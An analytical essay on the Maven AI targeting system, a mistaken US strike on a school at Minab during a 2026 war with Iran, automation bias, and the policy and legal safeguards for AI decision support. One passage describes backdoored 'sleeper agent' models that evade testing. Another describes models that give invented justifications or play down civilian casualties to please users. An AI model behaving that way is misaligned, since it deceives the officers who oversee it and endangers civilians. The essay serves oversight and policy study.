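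The published evidence fits the second error much better, because the label was older than the campaign and came from a human-run database. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. That also fits the second error, since a system can recommend a site because it is recorded as an "IRGC facility", without ever examining the building. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but we would still know little about what that person thought the software had done.

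Suppose a reviewer opens an entry that reads "IRGC naval facility, high confidence", with coordinates and a suitable missile listed beside it. The entry is neat, so it looks recent. If it also read "classification last confirmed 2013, imagery from 2019", the reviewer would have a reason to stop. (The dates are invented, apart from the approximate age of the images.) Adding this information would require only a date that the software probably already stores or could request, not a better image-recognition model.

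This over-reliance resembles an error of omission in Skitka's cockpit experiment, where students missed events that their aid did not announce. At Minab, people seem to have been reassured by the absence of a warning, although the software may never have been set up to give one.

Without Maven, the school would still have been in the database with the same wrong label. It might also have been on the first day's list, since American forces used outdated target data in attacks long before Maven existed. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of that data was 10 or 20 years old. Maven may have changed how many old entries a staff could turn into strikes in one day, and how sure people felt about each one.

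### How long 1,000 checks would take

If one careful check took 30 minutes, a figure invented for illustration, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That is a day's work for about 42 people on 12-hour shifts.

| Reviewers | Hours each works per day | Time to check 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 1 day |
| 10 (Central Command's civilian-harm team before the cuts) | 12 | About 4 days |
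| 1 (the team after the cuts) | 12 | About 6 weeks |

The old team could therefore have spent half an hour on every target on the first day's list in about the time that planners seem to have had. Its one remaining member could not have come close to finishing. The team also had other duties, and half an hour may be too short for a difficult site or too long for an isolated radar. But the calculation suggests that the obstacle was staffing and priorities, since a headquarters the size of Central Command could have found ten people for four days.

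If five of the 1,000 records were wrong, reviewers would spend 100 hours for each mistake they found. Hours alone are a poor measure of whether that review is worthwhile, because a mistake can involve a school full of children, as it did at Minab.

Staff had also identified many of the targets, studied them and put them through legal review years before the war, so nobody had to prepare 1,000 files from scratch. This saved time but created a danger, because a file that was accurate when an analyst finished it can become wrong while it sits on the list. In the last days before a strike on a fixed site, it is useful to check whether anything has changed since someone last confirmed what the site was.

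Software could help with this. Albergotti's sources described a procedure in which a human reviewer notices an anomaly and then asks for a computer-vision comparison. Running the comparison first would make better use of both the reviewers and the software. If a change-detection program compared old and new pictures of every fixed target and flagged 100 of the 1,000, people could examine those in 50 hours. The old picture would have to date from when analysts first classified the site, because comparing pictures from 2019 and 2026 could miss a wall built in 2017.

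Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies current procedures can speed up the same error. He said militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, so they don't get them. Wes Bryant, who until last year advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting, told The Intercept that Minab was a failure of basic targeting standards. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that commands have no excuse for not verifying their intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and as early as 2017 Shanahan could barely find people for those jobs.

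### The report that has not appeared

The Pentagon's full inquiry began in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

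On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab. It seems not to have released them in the first days of December either. Around then, part of another inquiry from the war's first weekend became known. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a nearly 400-page report on an Iranian attack in Kuwait that killed six American soldiers on 1 March. The Army has not made that report public, but it has briefed families of the dead, and CBS obtained a heavily redacted copy. Members of Congress have proposed forcing the release of the Minab report.

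Mark Esper, who was defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. Other headquarters that use Maven need the details for the same reason, including what reviewers saw on their screens, how old the data appeared to be, and whether anybody had told the staff that the software did not check it.

### Fast strikes and an unfinished war

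O'Connor's analysis describes a war that went well by one measure and badly by others. Nearly nine months after the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, his son leads the country, Iran is still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risk passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Axios reported that Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

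Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victury". On this argument, Maven helps a force to produce and attack as many targets as possible but does not assess whether those attacks will end the war on good terms. A leader who receives a rising count of targets every morning can mistake it for progress, much as American commanders in Vietnam did with body counts.

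The speed of strikes mostly determines when a force reaches the end of its target list. A force with 13,000 targets finishes in 13 days if it hits 1,000 a day, and in 130 days if it hits 100 a day. If the enemy keeps fighting after the last target is hit, the faster force faces the same problem sooner.

Still, a missile launcher may move within the hour, so hitting it quickly can save lives, and a surprise attack loses much of its value if it takes a week. The history O'Connor recounts also weakens the headline's claim that AI "betrayed" the war. The United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without today's AI, and failed to get decisive results there too. Curtis LeMay in Korea and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan both remarked on running short of targets. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran largely did what their designers intended. The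 Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that the software shortened the time from detection to strike, and concludes that analysts need to know when to question it.

These replies show that the software wasn't to blame for losing the war, but they don't address Feldstein's complaint that people treated its output as a measure of success. A government could test that complaint by publishing, alongside the number of targets, a few measures of progress toward its aims, such as how many tankers pass through the strait each week and how many missiles Iran still launches. If those measures barely changed while the target count rose from 1,000 to 13,000, the count was a poor guide to success.

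Faster intelligence can also cause trouble away from the battlefield. Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article cites a September CNN report that AI-produced intelligence led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces to make the ship submit to an inspection, and one source said the episode had nearly started a war. In the same article, the ethicist Joseph Chapa says it is difficult to use AI to decide faster because making sure its answer is right means slowing down.

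## Which safeguards exist, and who answers for a wrong recommendation?

Some staff behind the Minab strike reportedly relied on Maven to catch outdated information, though it may have had no such check. Armed forces can guard against such mistakes through training, software design, testing, limits on use, incident records and time for checking. Nobody seems to have tested most of these measures on military staffs that use AI, so the evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments and accidents.

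### Training and certification

The Georgetown research centre CSET recommends that operators learn what their system can and can't do, and that anyone involved in lethal operations pass an exam for their role. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.

Regular requalification matters because the software keeps changing. Suppose an analyst qualifies in March and knows that the detector mistakes gravel lorries for rocket launchers. In June the developers retrain it, and it now identifies the lorries correctly but misses launchers under nets. The analyst still double-checks every lorry and doesn't know to check for hidden launchers.

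Training didn't reduce errors of omission in Skitka's research, so a general warning against trusting the machine too much may do little for staff who rely on the absence of an alert. Giving them a short list of things the system does not check, such as the age of a target record, might help more. The West Point cadet experiment can't show whether military training helps.

Few users of the Pentagon's chat portal had any training by May 2026. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence department and the intelligence agencies to develop an AI curriculum within 120 days. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training the commanders who rely on the software and the technicians who maintain it. Commanders need it because they set how quickly everyone else has to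 check the software's recommendations.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

An interface can require officers to enter their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often officers change their minds and whether they were right to.

Participants in the cadet experiment and in Holbrook's simulated drone strikes all answered before they received advice. The cadets, who could still see the aircraft, usually stood by a correct answer. In Holbrook's task, where the picture had disappeared, most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Answering first seems to offer little protection to someone who can no longer look at the evidence. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither measures how much the order matters.

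This design also can't help with anything the software has left out. If a detector reduces 10,000 objects to 288 alerts, the officer can form an independent view of the 288 but never sees the other 9,712.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Confidence scores are meant to help users decide which recommendations to check. They do so only if they match the system's accuracy, and in the Air Force's experimental missile detector they did not. People may also respond to a mere claim that a system is reliable, as the cadets did.

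Written explanations have a similar problem. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Suppose a model identifies a building as a rocket store because of an old database label, but explains that "the loading bays are suitable for rockets". The officer can see the loading bays in the picture and feels reassured, although they played no part in the model's conclusion. A model may also tell users what they want to hear, for example by playing down civilian casualties that would complicate the mission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this among failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models, but don't report a case from a military operation.

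One proposal is for the Pentagon to buy only systems whose written reasoning is readable and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Developers can't yet guarantee this. Systems can more easily show the source and date of each fact, which an officer can check. Even if the model's stated reasons are unreliable, a log of which records it used, and when, lets an investigator trace a mistake afterwards.

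### Testing, and limits on where a system may work

Testing has to cover the conditions in which troops will use the system, as the snow in Ukraine and the green background in the Philippines showed. It also has to include many cases. A program with a 1 percent error rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 test cases without a mistake, so a perfect score on 300 cases can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1 percent. At 1,000 targets a day, that rate would mean about ten wrong ones.

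Tests also work badly when an enemy has tampered with the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it.

Congress has told the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models. The framework is due by June 2027 and assessments of "major" systems by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy law. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven easily qualifies, but its assessment could come 22 months after the war with Iran began. A targeting tool with only 40 users might not be assessed under this rule, however dangerous its mistakes. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding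 for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

A commander can also limit when and where a unit uses a system. CSET recommends deciding these limits in advance, according to the situation and the risk, and adjusting the software's settings as conditions change. But a commander can also loosen those settings, as officers said happened with Lavender's score threshold when targets ran short. The limits would be stronger if someone outside the operation had to approve any change to them.

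### Recording mistakes and reserving time

CSET proposes giving each unit a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the officers who run military safety programmes, to report mishaps and record both software flaws and user mistakes. These records should include near misses. If reviewers catch 49 of every 50 wrong recommendations, a unit that records only wrong strikes misses 49 of the 50 errors it could learn from.

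The records also have to reach the people who can act on them, which the 2019 note about the Minab school never did.

A rule on reviewing old records already existed. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that staff were supposed to recheck every fully developed target every three to five years, that they fell far behind, and that leaders accepted this. A calculation with invented numbers suggests that keeping up would have been feasible. Checking 20,000 developed targets every four years, at four hours per check, would take about 11 full-time analysts.

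Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. For 1,000 targets, a ten-minute review in each of the six phases would take 1,000 hours, or a day's work for 84 people on 12-hour shifts. Much of that effort would be wasted if each reviewer read the same database entry, as at Minab.

More human control isn't always safer. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine doesn't by itself make it safe. She notes that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles it better and manual corrections make crashes more likely. But engineers can test that computer on thousands of launches. A targeting recommendation is harder to test, because whether a building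 is still a barracks depends on what people have done there since the last picture was taken.

### Directive 3000.09 and the systems it leaves out

The Pentagon's main policy on machines that use force is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of either kind.

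The directive doesn't define that phrase. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The phrase doesn't require manual control of the weapon, so someone may assess the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate alone.

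Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three has to approve it again before troops use it. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews, but the 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

None of this applies to software that only recommends. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call that a critical gap, because such software shapes the decision before a person makes it. A drone that chooses among tanks by itself would normally need approval from senior officials twice. Software that ranks 1,000 buildings for piloted aircraft to bomb needs none under the directive, although the law of war and the Pentagon's ordinary targeting rules still apply.

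A rule covering every program that informs a decision would be too broad, since it could include weather forecasting software. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks targets for attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security notes that it is also unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fall in the directive's categories.

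NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year, but didn't require the update to cover decision-support systems. On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by these systems' targeting recommendations (Gallego (2026)). Neither a reply nor an updated directive seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have updated the directive without announcing it.

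The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, but the only edition the public can read is from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revised text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The new edition describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

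### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claims that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend.

Whether delay is worse than error depends on the tool. Soldiers can correct a flawed AI draft of an award recommendation and lose only some time, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. The 2026 defence law is more balanced on AI security because it requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing adoption against the benefit of reducing risk.

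The deadlines in the law and in NSPM-11 also put adoption well ahead of assessment.

| Deadline | What is due | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2026 | Procurement rules that bring in the most advanced models quickly | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard testing methods, for White House review | NSPM-11 |
| 1 June 2027 | Framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | 2026 defence law |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major systems | 2026 defence law |

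A new model could therefore be in use for 15 months before anyone has to assess it under the framework. The testing methods could fill part of that gap if the Pentagon applies them before each release.

The January memorandum also told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which brought it into conflict with Anthropic. The company refused to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The case for such limits is that a developer may know best where its model fails, and that commanders can't quietly drop a safeguard written into a contract. The case against them is that an unelected company would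 be deciding how a country fights, and might withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. NSPM-11 adopts the second view. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. An introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination rule as largely a response to this dispute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation in August, while an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September. Anthropic's limits would not have covered a strike like the one on Minab, because people approved it.

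### What the law of armed conflict requires

Under the law of armed conflict, the person who plans or decides on an attack has the same duties whether the recommendation came from software or a sergeant.

The main legal text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Law of War Manual contains similar duties.

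"Feasible" means what is practically possible at the time, so the duty to check depends on the time and equipment available. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information the actual commander had or should have had. The law sets no confidence score above which a strike becomes lawful.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI could weaken this standard without anyone changing the law. If every headquarters approves targets in a minute, a one-minute check may start to look reasonable, and more civilian deaths may be excused as honest mistakes. They defend delay because it gives people time to doubt and verify.

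Faster software could also raise the standard. If a program can compare old and new pictures of a building in ten seconds, the check is clearly feasible, and a commander who skips it has less of an excuse. Which effect is stronger will depend on what courts, military lawyers and commanders come to expect.

Woodcock and Dorsey also argue that American commanders should have known about the danger to the Minab school, because analysts had reported problems with the records. This argument is strong against the institution, which held the information and did not correct the database, but weaker against the person who approved the strike, unless that person knew the records were often out of date.

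### One approval

An invented case shows how duties and responsibility can shift. A system lists a warehouse as a rocket store with 92 percent confidence and recommends an aircraft that will be overhead for another 20 minutes. The system's record of the warehouse is four years old. A major with the authority to approve the strike does so. The warehouse turns out to be a shelter for families.

| What else was true | Was the check good enough? | Who would mainly answer |
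|---|---|---|
| A drone could have photographed the building in six minutes, and the major didn't send it | Probably not, because the check was feasible | The major |
| No drone was available, and a reliable report said that troops were loading rockets there for launch | Possibly, if the major also weighed the likely civilian harm | Perhaps no individual, though the state still answers for its forces |
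| The major's commander had ordered 40 approvals an hour, or one every 90 seconds | Probably not, but the order made a proper check impossible | The commander, and perhaps also the major |
| Another office knew about the families, but its database didn't connect to the target list | The major may have done everything possible | Whoever knew about the missing connection and could have fixed it |

The major's signature looks the same in all four cases. Investigators could tell the cases apart only with a record of what was on the screen, which drones were free and what orders the major had received.

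Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets. This would prevent people from shifting the blame to one another. But if the named person is always the one who approves the engagement, a junior officer may take the blame for errors in a database that nobody maintained. Naming a second person to answer for the age and accuracy of the data would reduce that risk.

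Suppliers may also share responsibility, for instance if they hide a known fault. Under NSPM-11, a company may not materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which makes it harder for the government to blame a supplier for a fault the government already knew about.

### Should lawyers review the software as a weapon?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare and review them too.

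One argument for a legal review is that software that decides which buildings a staff will consider strongly influences whom the force attacks. A review would also make someone ask about error rates and old data before the first strike. The main objection is that a platform such as Maven also tracks trucks and ammunition, changes every few months, and gives good or bad results depending on the data and the staff. A lawyer could approve the software and know little about how a headquarters was using it six months later.

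Reviewing a particular use would avoid some of these difficulties. Lawyers could assess, for example, the ranking of fixed targets from the existing database with two minutes for each approval, and repeat the review if the model, the data or the time allowed changed. For the Iran campaign, such a review would have had to consider how old the records were.

### International texts

Two international texts mention automation bias by name, according to Kahn. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the United States launched in 2023. The other is the draft that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has been negotiating. Naming the problem helps make it a normal subject for military training, but neither text requires states to publish how often their operators accept wrong advice.

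The UN talks also concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on them might not cover a system whose recommendations a person must approve. The UN began discussing these weapons in 2013, and in 2023 the Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban them.

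### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the months after Minab, and parts of those bills went into the drafts of the 2027 defence policy law. The armed services committees of both chambers approved their versions of the law in June.

The Senate draft would write the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgement into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI in choosing nuclear targets. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether AI is weakening soldiers' essential skills.

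The House draft is less detailed and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. But it would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves "autonomous systems or artificial intelligence-enabled systems". On a plain reading, that includes a strike recommended by Maven, so the draft comes closer than NSPM-11 to filling the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe.

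Both drafts also address the unpublished Minab report. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times. This deadline is weak because the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared the investigation finished, and in October it said the work was still under way. The committee also might not be able to publish the report.

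None of these provisions was law by early December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and that disputes over spending and Iran were obstacles. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027, when any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse. Senator Jack Reed, who helped write the bill behind the Senate's AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).
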